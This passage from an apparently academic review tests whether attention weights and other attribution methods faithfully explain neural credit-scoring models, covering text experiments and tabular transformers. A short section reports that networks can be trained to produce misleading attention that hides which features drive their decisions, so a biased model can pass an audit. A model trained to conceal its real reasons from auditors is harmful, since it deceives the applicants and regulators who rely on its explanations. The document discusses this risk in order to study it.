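All these tests feed the model altered records of a kind it was not trained on. A procedure called ROAR avoids this by deleting the highest-ranked features from the training data and retraining the model. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted features held information that the remaining ones could not replace. But the retrained model is a different one, and without utilisation it may learn to rely on balance and predict just as well, even if the original relied heavily on utilisation.

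Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measure how much a feature adds to what the rest of the record already indicates about default. If applicants with the same other characteristics have a default probability of 10%, and learning one applicant's card use raises it to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 and the card use adds log(2.25) = 0.81 units of evidence. If the record contains two copies of the same delinquency indicator, each adds zero, because the other already provides the same information. The measure is useful for deciding what data to collect, but Sudjianto and Burakov say it does not give the reasons for a refusal, which depend on the score the applicant received.

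Retraining also adds noise. In their simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov estimated this evidence more accurately when they predicted the full model's probabilities from the remaining features than when they fitted a separate model to the default outcomes.

A check that takes less computation is to replace a network's trained parameters with random numbers and compute the explanation again. Sarpong and Commey cover such "sanity checks" in their survey of attribution methods. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned, which is enough reason to reject it. Passing is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Attention weights would nearly always pass because the network computes them from its parameters, and March's misleading weight would pass too.

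With synthetic data, researchers write the rule that generates defaults, so they know the true causes in advance. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) does this with tabular data and notes that comparatively few studies have done so for methods specific to one type of model. However, a trained network may have learned a different rule. If the true rule uses utilisation but the network has learned to use balance, a faithful explanation will name balance and fail the test. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) avoids this problem by applying the attribution methods to the true rule instead of a trained network. This tests the methods against a known answer, but doesn't show how they perform on a network that has learned its rule from data.

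### Impossible applicants

Researchers who study text can delete a word. Liu and colleagues do this, set the word's attention weight to zero, and replace the word with a placeholder, then average the three results. But a column in a loan table usually needs a value, and zero is rarely neutral. For example, a utilisation of zero describes a borrower who owes nothing on the card.

Many fields in a credit record are also arithmetically related. An applicant with a limit of $10,000 and a balance of $9,000 has a utilisation of 0.9. Suppose a researcher "removes" utilisation by replacing it with the average, 0.4. The record now describes an impossible applicant, who owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit but has used 40% of it. The model was trained on no examples like this, so its output may have little to do with how it treats real people. This problem affects every measure that relies on the altered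 record.

Counts of late payments pose the same problem. The data in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) include the number of accounts 30 days late in the past year and the number 60 days late in the past six months. Every account in the second count is also in the first, so setting only the first to zero produces a contradiction.

Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilisation as a single block and change them together. This removes the contradiction, but the explanation can then show only the effect of card use as a whole, not of each field within it. Blocks also don't account for looser connections, such as the tendency of heavy card users to have more debt elsewhere.

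Another option is to fill in a missing feature with values from applicants whose other features match. This keeps the altered records realistic, but it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Sarpong and Commey point out that this conditional approach agrees with the simpler one, which draws replacement values without regard to the rest of the record, only if the features are independent. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that restricts the calculation to realistic inputs. The resulting values are less sensitive to the model's behaviour on unrealistic records but somewhat less accurate about what causes the output.

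This choice can change the result on real credit data. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, FinRegLab (2023) tested tools that each named four features for 3,000 rejected credit card applicants. The neighbour test found real applicants with similar values on those features and checked whether the model rejected them too, which is similar to sufficiency. The perturbation test changed the four features, in a favourable direction where possible, and recorded the fall in predicted risk, which is closer to comprehensiveness. For a logistic regression, the SHAP-based tools ranked better on average than the LIME-based ones on the neighbour test (3.83 against 7.33, out of nine tools) but worse on the perturbation test (5.67 against 3.67).

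Real neighbours never have impossible combinations of features, but they tend to resemble the applicant in more than the four named features, so the test can attribute the effects of other features to those four. Changing only the four features has the opposite weakness. FinRegLab warns that it understates their effects, because related features move together in real records.

### Choosing a test

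Shanklin and colleagues think that most of this disagreement is to be expected. They describe a test in three parts: the comparisons it makes between the original record and altered ones, the assessment of the model's response to each, and the aggregation of those assessments into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, including these:

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
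|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The record without the named features | Fall in the score | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The record with only the named features | How little the score falls | None needed |
| Infidelity | Records with randomly chosen changes | Squared error of the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Records with random groups of features replaced | Actual change, paired with the group's total attribution | Correlation |
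| Prediction gap | Records with noise added to the top-ranked features | Size of the change, in either direction | Average |

Retraining does not fit the scheme, because it changes the model as well as the record.

In their view, these measures all assess accuracy about the model's behaviour, but they check different claims. An explanation that names utilisation can reasonably be read as "the refusal depended on utilisation" or "high utilisation was enough for a refusal", and in the case above only the second is right. The choice between these readings has to be based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to refusal notices, where these considerations settle some of the choices and leave others open.

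This seems right, but it could let a lender pick a test that gives a favourable result and justify the choice afterwards. Running several tests helps only if they work differently. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large comparison based partly on images, found that measures with similar mechanisms tend to produce similar rankings, so agreement among them may add little evidence.

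Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, raise the more basic worry that the measures do not work. They trained decision trees on sets of 50,000 simple images of shapes, treated the splits along each tree's path as a perfect explanation, and scored that explanation on four measures using another 2,000 images from each set. Two correlation measures should have been 1 but averaged 0.79 and 0.78. With a textured background instead of a black one, which makes altered images look less like the training data, these averages fell to 0.30 and 0.49, and average infidelity rose from about 6 to about 86 million. They conclude that current measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

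Their perfect explanation is questionable because they scored each pixel on the path by how well its split sorted the training data, and there is no reason to expect this to match how much the output changes when the pixel changes. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the explanation they used as the reference. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) suggests a less demanding standard called diagnosticity, the chance that a measure gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Shanklin and colleagues describe the less faithful explanation as being, in practice, a random one. A measure that can spot a random explanation may still be unable to separate two non-random ones.

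The worse results on textured backgrounds are harder to dismiss, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built the ground-truth explanations the same way for both sets of images. Credit records with related fields probably resemble the textured images more than the black ones, so a test that changes one field at a time is likely to be least reliable where the fields are most closely related.

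## Experiments on attention weights in text models

Most experiments on attention as an explanation use text, partly because words are easy to delete. Jain and Wallace began the dispute by arguing that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently in the networks they tested.

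### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace trained networks on seven binary classification tasks, such as whether a film review was positive and whether a hospital discharge summary belonged to a patient with diabetes. They also trained networks to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards. For comparison, they used a much simpler "averaging" encoder that processes each word separately before the attention step.

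"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other rankings of the words. One used gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other left out each word in turn and recorded the change in the output. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order.

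| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | Averaging encoder, gradients | BiLSTM, leaving words out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (Stanford) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
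| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

The ranges cover the averages for the two classes in each task. The simple encoder did much better on every task, although some of its advantage comes from how the gradient test works. When the attention weights are held fixed, a word's gradient in this averaging network is its weight multiplied by another term, so gradients and weights should partly agree. But leaving words out, which lets the network recompute its weights, produced a similar difference, with correlations averaging about 0.375 higher for the simple encoder.

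Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM does worse because it mixes information between words before the attention step. The simple encoder was markedly worse than the BiLSTM at question answering but about as accurate at classification, so weights that are easier to interpret need not mean much lower accuracy.

One objection is that most words in a long text are irrelevant, and the noise in their ranking lowers any rank correlation. Jain and Wallace accept this but point out that the same noise should lower the correlation between gradients and the effect of leaving words out. On average, that correlation was over 0.2 higher than the one between attention and the effect of leaving words out. Jain and Wallace do not treat either gradients or leaving words out as the truth, and they leave open the possibility that attention agrees with these measures about the top few words.

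### Shuffled and substituted weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times without changing the vectors. The output often changed little, even when one word had originally received a large weight. In one negative film review, the BiLSTM put a large weight on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

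They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged. For a single alternative set $\tilde\alpha$ and a two-way classification, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\; \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted probability and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. For many texts, the search found alternative weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In the film review, the alternative weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction was still 0.01. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one of the original weights was large.

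The diabetes task was an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were almost certain signs of the disease. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights often produced much the same prediction. Attention may therefore be more informative about one outcome than the other, even within a single network.

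### Removing the items with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the weights identify which vectors entering the attention step matter most. They set a vector's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and ran the classifier again. Half of their networks applied attention first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, while the other half applied it to all the words in a single step. The tests altered only the final set of weights. The networks sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings on five- or ten-class scales.

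Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item. The exceptions mostly involved items with similar weights. But the two removals often had almost the same effect even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the vast majority of texts, removing the top item did not change the predicted class. Serrano and Smith found this surprising in the networks that attended to sentences, because these typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight. They suggest that several sentences often carry the same evidence.

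The formula for a weighted average supports this explanation. In the one-step network with a linear output described earlier, removing item $i$ and rescaling the other weights changes the log-odds by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(\bar v - v_i), \qquad \bar v = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

An item with a large weight has little effect if its value is close to the average. In a text where every sentence is about sport, all the values may be close to the average.

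Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. Removing items in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order. But in 10 of the 16 models with encoders, ordering them by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight took fewer removals than ordering by attention for more than half of the texts. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often did slightly better. In the one-step network, that gradient is the item's value and the product is its contribution, so this is roughly what the mathematics predicts. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, which seems fair because the attention weight leaves out the item's value.

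### The case for trained attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed their experiment substituting attention weights. In a trained network, the component that computes these weights learns together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace disconnected that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any one trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one ("existence does not entail exclusivity").

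"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed tests that keep more of the network intact than shuffling its attention weights does. The first test was whether the network needs attention at all. Accuracy was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Fixing all the attention weights to be equal lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. In both news tasks and the Stanford sentiment task, F1 fell by less than 0.01. If equal weights work just as well on a task, good results with shuffled weights on that task are weak evidence about attention in other tasks.

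Another test compared the attention weights of eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were fairly stable on the Stanford data but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for this group less remarkable. The variation would still worry a lender, since retraining a network could change an applicant's explanation even if the data and design stayed the same.

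The third test took the weights from one network and used them in a simpler one that processed each word separately.

| F1 of the simple network with | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
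| Weights from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with its own on all four tasks, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. In a fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter produced the adversarial weights by training a complete network to copy the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. They found such networks, but the weights were less extreme than the ones found by searching text by text. The simple network also performed worse with these adversarial weights than with the original ones, except on anaemia, where it did equally well.

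The simple-network test shows that attention picks out informative words, but not that the LSTM relied on those words in proportion to their weights. The weights may also carry some of what the LSTM learned from context. Wiegreffe and Pinter refuted the argument that attention cannot explain a prediction because other weights would give the same one. However, they called the evidence of weak correlations for recurrent encoders convincing.

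Their objection to changing weights in isolation is still influential. Eggen and colleagues repeat it for transformers, arguing that altering the weights without retraining creates a network that does not match any valid trained solution. The objection also applies to Serrano and Smith's removals, although rescaling the remaining weights keeps the blended vector within a more realistic range.

### Attention trained to mislead

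Pruthi and colleagues (2019) trained complete networks to produce misleading attention, which avoids the objection about disconnected weights. They penalised attention to words already known to matter for the task, and accuracy hardly changed, according to the summary in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021). Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, consider this a threat because someone could train a biased model to hide its real reasons.

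A lender could, in principle, train a network to put almost no attention on a sensitive field while using the same information through other vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments suggest that ordinary training seldom produces very misleading weights, but an auditor who sees only a heatmap cannot tell whether the network was deliberately trained to mislead.

### Results of the sign test

Even when attention weights correctly identify the inputs that influence a prediction, they can fail to show whether those inputs support or oppose it. Liu and colleagues applied their test for this error to nine datasets of text and images. For raw attention, a violation means that the model became more confident in its prediction after the input with the highest weight was removed.

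| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The middle rows show that the gradient's sign indicates the direction of the effect, and that its size helps to select an item that matters. But the full product of weight and gradient does well partly because of how the test was designed. Liu and colleagues averaged three removal methods, one of which set the item's attention weight to zero, and the product is a first-order estimate of the effect of doing that. The other two methods provide a more independent check.

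Other measures can fail to detect violations. In two models that answer questions about images, raw attention scored well on sufficiency despite violation rates of about 40%. The low rates in the table may not hold for much deeper models, because violations became more common for almost all the explanation methods when Liu and colleagues added non-linear layers to their text networks.

### Changing the training

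Tutek and Šnajder convincingly explain why shuffling often has little effect. They rewrote the prediction as a weighted average of per-word values, as in the formula for $z$ earlier, and converted each value into the probability that the network would predict if that word had all the weight. In an ordinary BiLSTM, many neutral words gave nearly the same probability as the whole text. For business and world news, the average per-word probability was 0.887. The encoder had spread the answer across the text, and changing the weights makes little difference to an average of similar values.

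They tried to keep each vector $h_t$ closer to the original vector $e_t$ of its own word. One method adds a penalty to the training objective, where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

One method adds a penalty during training, and another makes the network predict hidden words as a second task. Tutek and Šnajder tested two formulas for computing attention scores. With one of them, additive attention, shuffling the weights lowered an ordinary network's F1 on the Stanford sentences by 5.0 points. The drop was 18.0 points with the penalty and 15.6 with the hidden-word task. Without shuffling, F1 fell only from 84.2 to 83.5 with the penalty and to 82.8 with the hidden-word task. The penalty also reduced the average per-word probability for the news task to 0.615.

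Other results were less consistent. With the other attention formula, the hidden-word task did not make predictions on the Stanford sentences more sensitive to shuffling. Adding recurrent layers made predictions less sensitive. An ordinary network with three such layers lost only 0.7 points when its attention weights were shuffled. Tutek and Šnajder call these tests of extra layers far from conclusive.

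Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that sensitivity to the weights is not the same as faithfulness. In the earlier example, swapping the weights on March and April would raise the borrower's log-odds considerably, yet the larger original weight was on the wrong month. Tutek and Šnajder's methods seem to remove one obstacle to faithfulness without guaranteeing it.

Chrysostomou and Aletras changed the network by giving every word $x_i$ in the vocabulary its own learned score, $s_{x_i}$, that does not depend on context:

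$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i} h_i$$

One test of the explanations was how often the predicted class changed when the top-ranked word was removed from the text. With one type of attention and the simplest version of the score, the modification made raw attention slightly worse, lowering this rate from 8.4% to 7.3%, but raised the rate for the attention weight times its gradient from 11.7% to 14.0%. The share of words that had to be removed before the class changed fell only from 44% to 39% for raw attention, but from 32% to 17% for the product.

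This difference makes sense because the network now multiplies each vector by both $\alpha_i$ and $s_{x_i}$. The gradient reflects the new score, which $\alpha_i$ alone leaves out. The method therefore improves gradient-based explanations that use attention much more than explanations based on attention weights alone.

Simple encoders again did better. Without the new scores, removing the word with the highest weight times gradient changed 13.7% of predictions in a network that processed words separately, 8.3% in an LSTM and 5.7% in BERT. But these comparisons are between different models, and a model whose predictions change easily will look better on this test under almost any ranking. The same caution applies to comparing the networks before and after Chrysostomou and Aletras changed them.

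### What people make of attention maps

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained attention to match the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. They used two sentence datasets, one for deciding whether one thing was good or bad for another, and one for deciding what opinion one party held of another. When the network was told that a relation existed, the extra training raised accuracy from 80.4% to 88.7% on the first task and from 62.4% to 68.7% on the second.

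The faithfulness test measured how many words a reader would have to check, starting with the largest attention weight, to reach the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Training attention on human reasons reduced this number from about 8.5 to 2.0 for correct predictions on the good-or-bad task, and 100 annotated examples were enough for nearly all of the improvement. Such training can therefore make attention more faithful as well as more plausible.

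On the opinion task, the trained attention looked sensible to people but was a poor guide to which words most influenced the model. Crowd workers made about 700 judgements and found it sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for ordinary attention. But a reader checking words in order of attention would have had to check about 17 to find the most influential one, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the attention. In a random order, that share would be about 50%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the cause was overly long annotations, which averaged more than four words and often included words that the model did not need.

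This result is a direct reason for caution about asking credit officers to approve heatmaps. People judged the maps by whether the highlighted words looked like good reasons, and they could not see which words the network used. The faithfulness test is also imperfect, because it assumes that the effect of removing one word identifies the main reason. That flaw does not make the human judgements better evidence of faithfulness.

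Explanations might also help people predict when a model will be wrong. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people in nine groups. Participants saw a network's classifications of bird images, and most groups also saw one type of explanation. They then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. The groups that saw heatmaps did no better than the group that saw no explanation. Groups that saw explanations based on recognisable concepts, or on changes to the image that would alter the prediction, did significantly better.

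The title is broader than this experiment supports. The network was not an attention model, and the heatmaps came from LIME and four other methods of highlighting parts of an image. The study is therefore evidence about highlighting as a way of presenting explanations. It gives some reason to doubt that highlighting transactions in colour would help a credit officer, but it does not show whether attention weights are faithful.

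### Gradients and attention in transformers

By 2025, researchers were increasingly treating attention as one part of an explanation. Eggen and colleagues tested this on three BERT text classifiers. BERT bases its classification on the final vector of a special marker added to the text. They therefore took the attention from this marker to each word, multiplied it by the positive part of its gradient, and averaged the results over layers and heads. They present the scores as Shapley values, but the Shapley calculation in this version only rescales the products, so the gain comes from the gradient.

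The table gives the comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better.

| Explanation | Short film sentences and longer ones | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the marker | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Raw attention was clearly better than chance but clearly worse than the combined method. SHAP did better on the news topics and had better sufficiency scores on both news and film reviews. The combined method needs much less computation, since it takes one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP runs the model many times on altered inputs. For a lender that has to explain millions of predictions, this could matter more than the small differences in these scores.

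Raw attention remains hard to interpret in newer language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a model sometimes produces a word that its instructions tell it not to use. Just before the model avoided or produced the forbidden word, its average attention to that word in the instructions was 0.012 when it succeeded and 0.011 when it failed. Its average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. A reader could not have used these averages to tell obedience from failure, though averaging over heads may hide differences in particular heads.

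### From text to credit records

These results are most relevant to payment histories and transaction descriptions. Recurrent networks that read monthly records mix their inputs much as a BiLSTM does, and transformers such as nuFormer mix theirs through many layers. For both, the text experiments are good reason to distrust raw attention weights and to check whether a simpler encoder would predict almost as well.

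The numerical results from text models do not carry over to credit data. A film review may contain dozens of words that support the same conclusion, while a loan table may have only 24 columns. That could make each column harder to replace, although balances, limits and utilisation also overlap. It is also unclear how often credit data resemble the diabetes task, where a few near-certain signs made attention more informative. A recent bankruptcy might be such a sign for some applicants, but default is usually much harder to predict than the topic of a news article.

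The tests also need different thresholds for credit. Jain and Wallace treated a change of up to 0.01 in probability as negligible, which is reasonable when a film review has a 0.99 probability of being positive. But only about 1.7% of the Italian firms that Crosato and colleagues studied failed. A change of 0.01 could raise a firm's estimated risk from 1.7% to 2.7%, an increase of more than half, which could change the interest rate it pays. In the text experiments, a decision counts as changed when another class becomes the most likely, but a lender may refuse applicants whose probability of default is far below 50%. A credit version of these experiments should therefore measure changes in log-odds and use the lender's cut-off.

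## Tests of attention on tables of data, including credit records

A loan table has a row for each borrower and a column for each feature, and attention can run in either direction. Column attention combines the features of one applicant and weights features such as income and utilisation, while row attention combines information from different borrowers and weights other people. A weight of 0.6 could therefore be on the applicant's own utilisation or on somebody who defaulted three years ago. Some networks use both directions, so readers can't interpret a chart of their weights without knowing which direction it shows.

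### How a transformer reads one applicant's columns

The best-known design for column attention is the FT-Transformer, from Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*. It first turns each feature into a vector. For a numerical feature $j$ with value $x_j$, the vector is

$$T_j = b_j + x_j W_j$$

The network learns a separate $b_j$ and $W_j$ for every column, so the vector identifies the column as well as the value. For a categorical feature, such as type of housing, the network looks up a learned vector for the category and adds $b_j$. It then appends a special marker to the set of feature vectors and passes them all through several transformer layers. It computes the borrower's prediction from the marker's final vector, without using other borrowers' data.

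Like other multilayer transformers, the FT-Transformer mixes the columns after its first layer and does not meet the conditions for reading exact contributions from its attention weights. So only experiments can show whether those weights are still a useful guide.

### Average attention against average importance

Gorishniy and colleagues took the marker's attention to each column and averaged it over all heads, all layers and all rows of the training data:

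$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{H L}\sum_{h,l} p_{ihl}$$

Here $p_{ihl}$ is the list of weights for row $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. They compared the resulting ranking of columns with permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time among the rows and measures how much worse the predictions become. They did the same for integrated gradients, which adds up the output's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The table gives the rank correlations with permutation importance, averaged over five runs.

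| Dataset | Columns | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Helena (anonymised) | 27 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Jannis (anonymised) | 54 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Higgs (simulated physics) | 28 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| ALOI (images) | 128 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Year (audio) | 90 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Covertype (forests) | 54 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Microsoft (search queries) | 136 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

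Across the eight datasets, none of which concerns credit, attention averages 0.84 and integrated gradients 0.74. Gorishniy and colleagues conclude only that averaged attention maps perform well for the computation they require. For each row, the maps need one pass through the network, whereas permutation importance needs one pass per column plus one more.

These correlations are much stronger than those Jain and Wallace found for text, but the two experiments measure different things. Jain and Wallace compared rankings within individual texts, while these correlations use attention averaged over thousands of rows, which is possible because every row of a table has the same columns. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual attention maps, but it also removes the information about a single application that a refused applicant would want.

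Average attention can correlate highly with permutation importance even if the attention weights never vary from one applicant to the next. Suppose a lender's network relies on payment record for applicants with long credit files and on income for those with short ones. Long files are slightly more common, so payment record has the higher permutation importance. If attention were 0.6 on payment record and 0.4 on income for every applicant, the average weights would rank the two features correctly, but payment record would be the wrong main reason for everyone with a short file.

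Permutation importance, the reference measure, has its own weakness, because shuffling utilisation while leaving balance and limit unchanged produces the impossible applicants described earlier. It intervenes on the inputs, but Gorishniy and colleagues only correlated its results with attention. They did not change the attention weights to test whether the predictions also changed.

### Heads that matter and heads that do not

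Averaging over heads assumes that each head deserves an equal say. JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, tested how unequal the heads are. They used TransTab, a transformer for tables, with eight heads in each of six layers, and scored each head by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\text{Att}_h(x)^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

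where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output for record $x$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, which measures the prediction error. The product estimates how much the loss would change without the head.

They then removed heads from trained networks on 40 datasets, in order of score or at random, and measured the AUC after removing 10, 20, 30 and 40 of the 48 heads. In 116 of the 160 comparisons (72.5%), removing the lowest-scoring heads first gave the best result. Two of the six strategies removed the lowest-scoring heads first, so chance would give about a third. Removing the highest-scoring heads first did significantly more damage than removing heads at random. The important heads were scattered across the layers, and their positions differed between datasets.

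This is a real intervention, and it gives a reason to distrust a plain average over heads, since the network may not need many of them. But the score rates whole heads and does not show which features each one passes on. It also cannot be computed for a new applicant, because the loss depends on whether the borrower repaid. The paper's list of datasets is in a code repository, and the ones the paper discusses in detail concern handwriting, eye movements, eucalyptus trees and software defects.

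### Columns whose importance is known in advance

Researchers can use artificial data to test whether attention picks out the columns they know to be informative. Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* for sTabNet, a network that gives each input column an attention weight before a sparsely connected layer. They generated tables with 1,000 rows, six classes and 100 columns (10 informative and 90 noise), and varied how hard the classes were to separate.

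The attention weights separated the informative columns from the noise more clearly than SHAP or the built-in importance scores did for XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree model. When Raieli and colleagues added more noise columns, XGBoost's importance scores for the informative columns fell, while the attention weights held steady. They also removed columns one by one and retrained. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the columns with the most attention first.

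Raieli and colleagues conclude that attention outperforms SHAP, but their experiment cannot show this because it used SHAP to explain the boosted trees and attention to explain sTabNet. On the hardest tables, the trees' predictions were close to guesses, and a faithful explanation of a model that cannot distinguish signal from noise should not distinguish them either. They come close to making this point when they note that the SHAP values depend on how well the trees predict. A fair comparison would apply both methods to sTabNet.

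The removal test has the usual limitation of retraining tests. Telling useful columns from pure noise is also easier than weighing the columns of a credit file, where balance, limit and utilisation are all informative and partly interchangeable. The experiment does not show how a model would divide its attention among them.

In a real breast cancer dataset, many of the 100 genes with the most attention were already linked to cancer, which makes the weights plausible. Like the tests on artificial tables, this test concerns averages over many cases and provides little information about any one of them.

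### Masks and paths for a single case

TabNet, a better-known network than sTabNet, is built to select features separately for each case. At each processing step, it computes a mask, which is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each column. It then multiplies the raw columns by the mask and processes the result. This avoids one problem of the FT-Transformer, because a mask value for income always applies to income itself rather than to a vector that other columns have already been mixed into.

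The mask still shows only how much of a column enters a step. The processing that follows is non-linear, so a mask value of 0.5 doesn't show the size or direction of the column's effect on the estimated risk. The masks also depend on the applicant's record. TabNet processes all the columns before it computes the first mask, so a column with a mask value of zero at every step can still affect the decision by changing which other columns the network selects. In the comparison by Gorishniy and colleagues, TabNet had the worst average rank of nine neural networks (7.5, against 1.8 for the FT-Transformer), so a lender that chooses TabNet for its masks might also get less accurate predictions.

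Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023), in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, kept the transformer and tried to follow its attention through every layer. They first sorted the columns into groups with a common meaning, which for a loan might be income, existing debts and payment record. They trained an ordinary network with four heads per layer, and then trained a second network, the "student", to copy its predictions with only one head per layer. The student has one table of weights $A^l$ in each of its $M$ layers, so a route from an input group $i_0$ to a final position $i_M$ has a single strength:

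$$\prod_{l=1}^{M} a^{l}_{i_{l-1},\, i_l}$$

The explanation is the group at the start of the strongest route.

Attention rollout adds up the strengths of all routes from an input to the final position, so it can disagree with the rule that uses only the strongest route. Suppose payment record reaches the final position by one route with a strength of 0.30, while existing debts reach it by two routes of 0.25 each. The strongest-route rule ranks payment record first, but rollout ranks existing debts first, with a total of 0.50. Neither rule shows whether an input raised or lowered the predicted risk.

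If the lender decides with the original network, the student's attention is a post hoc explanation of that network, even though it is intrinsic to the student. Students can also differ between training runs. Treviño Gavito and colleagues trained each one five or ten times and reported the group that ranked first most often. Their training objective also rewards spreading the weights more evenly, and they chose the strength of that reward separately for each dataset, so the weights partly reflect that choice.

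They compare the groups with those chosen by gradient, perturbation and other attention methods, which measures agreement between explanations. They do not claim more than this, since they define an explanation as a plausible rationale that need not be faithful. One of their datasets covers forests, another covers network intrusions, and the third is proprietary, with about 100 columns and no stated subject.

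### Row attention: predicting from past borrowers

Tabular foundation models are recent neural networks that their developers train once, on a large number of other tables. A lender then gives the network a table of past borrowers with known outcomes, called the context, along with the new applicant's record, and the network returns a prediction without further training. Scorecards have no equivalent of this process. TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, had the highest average AUC in the credit benchmark by Baesens and colleagues.

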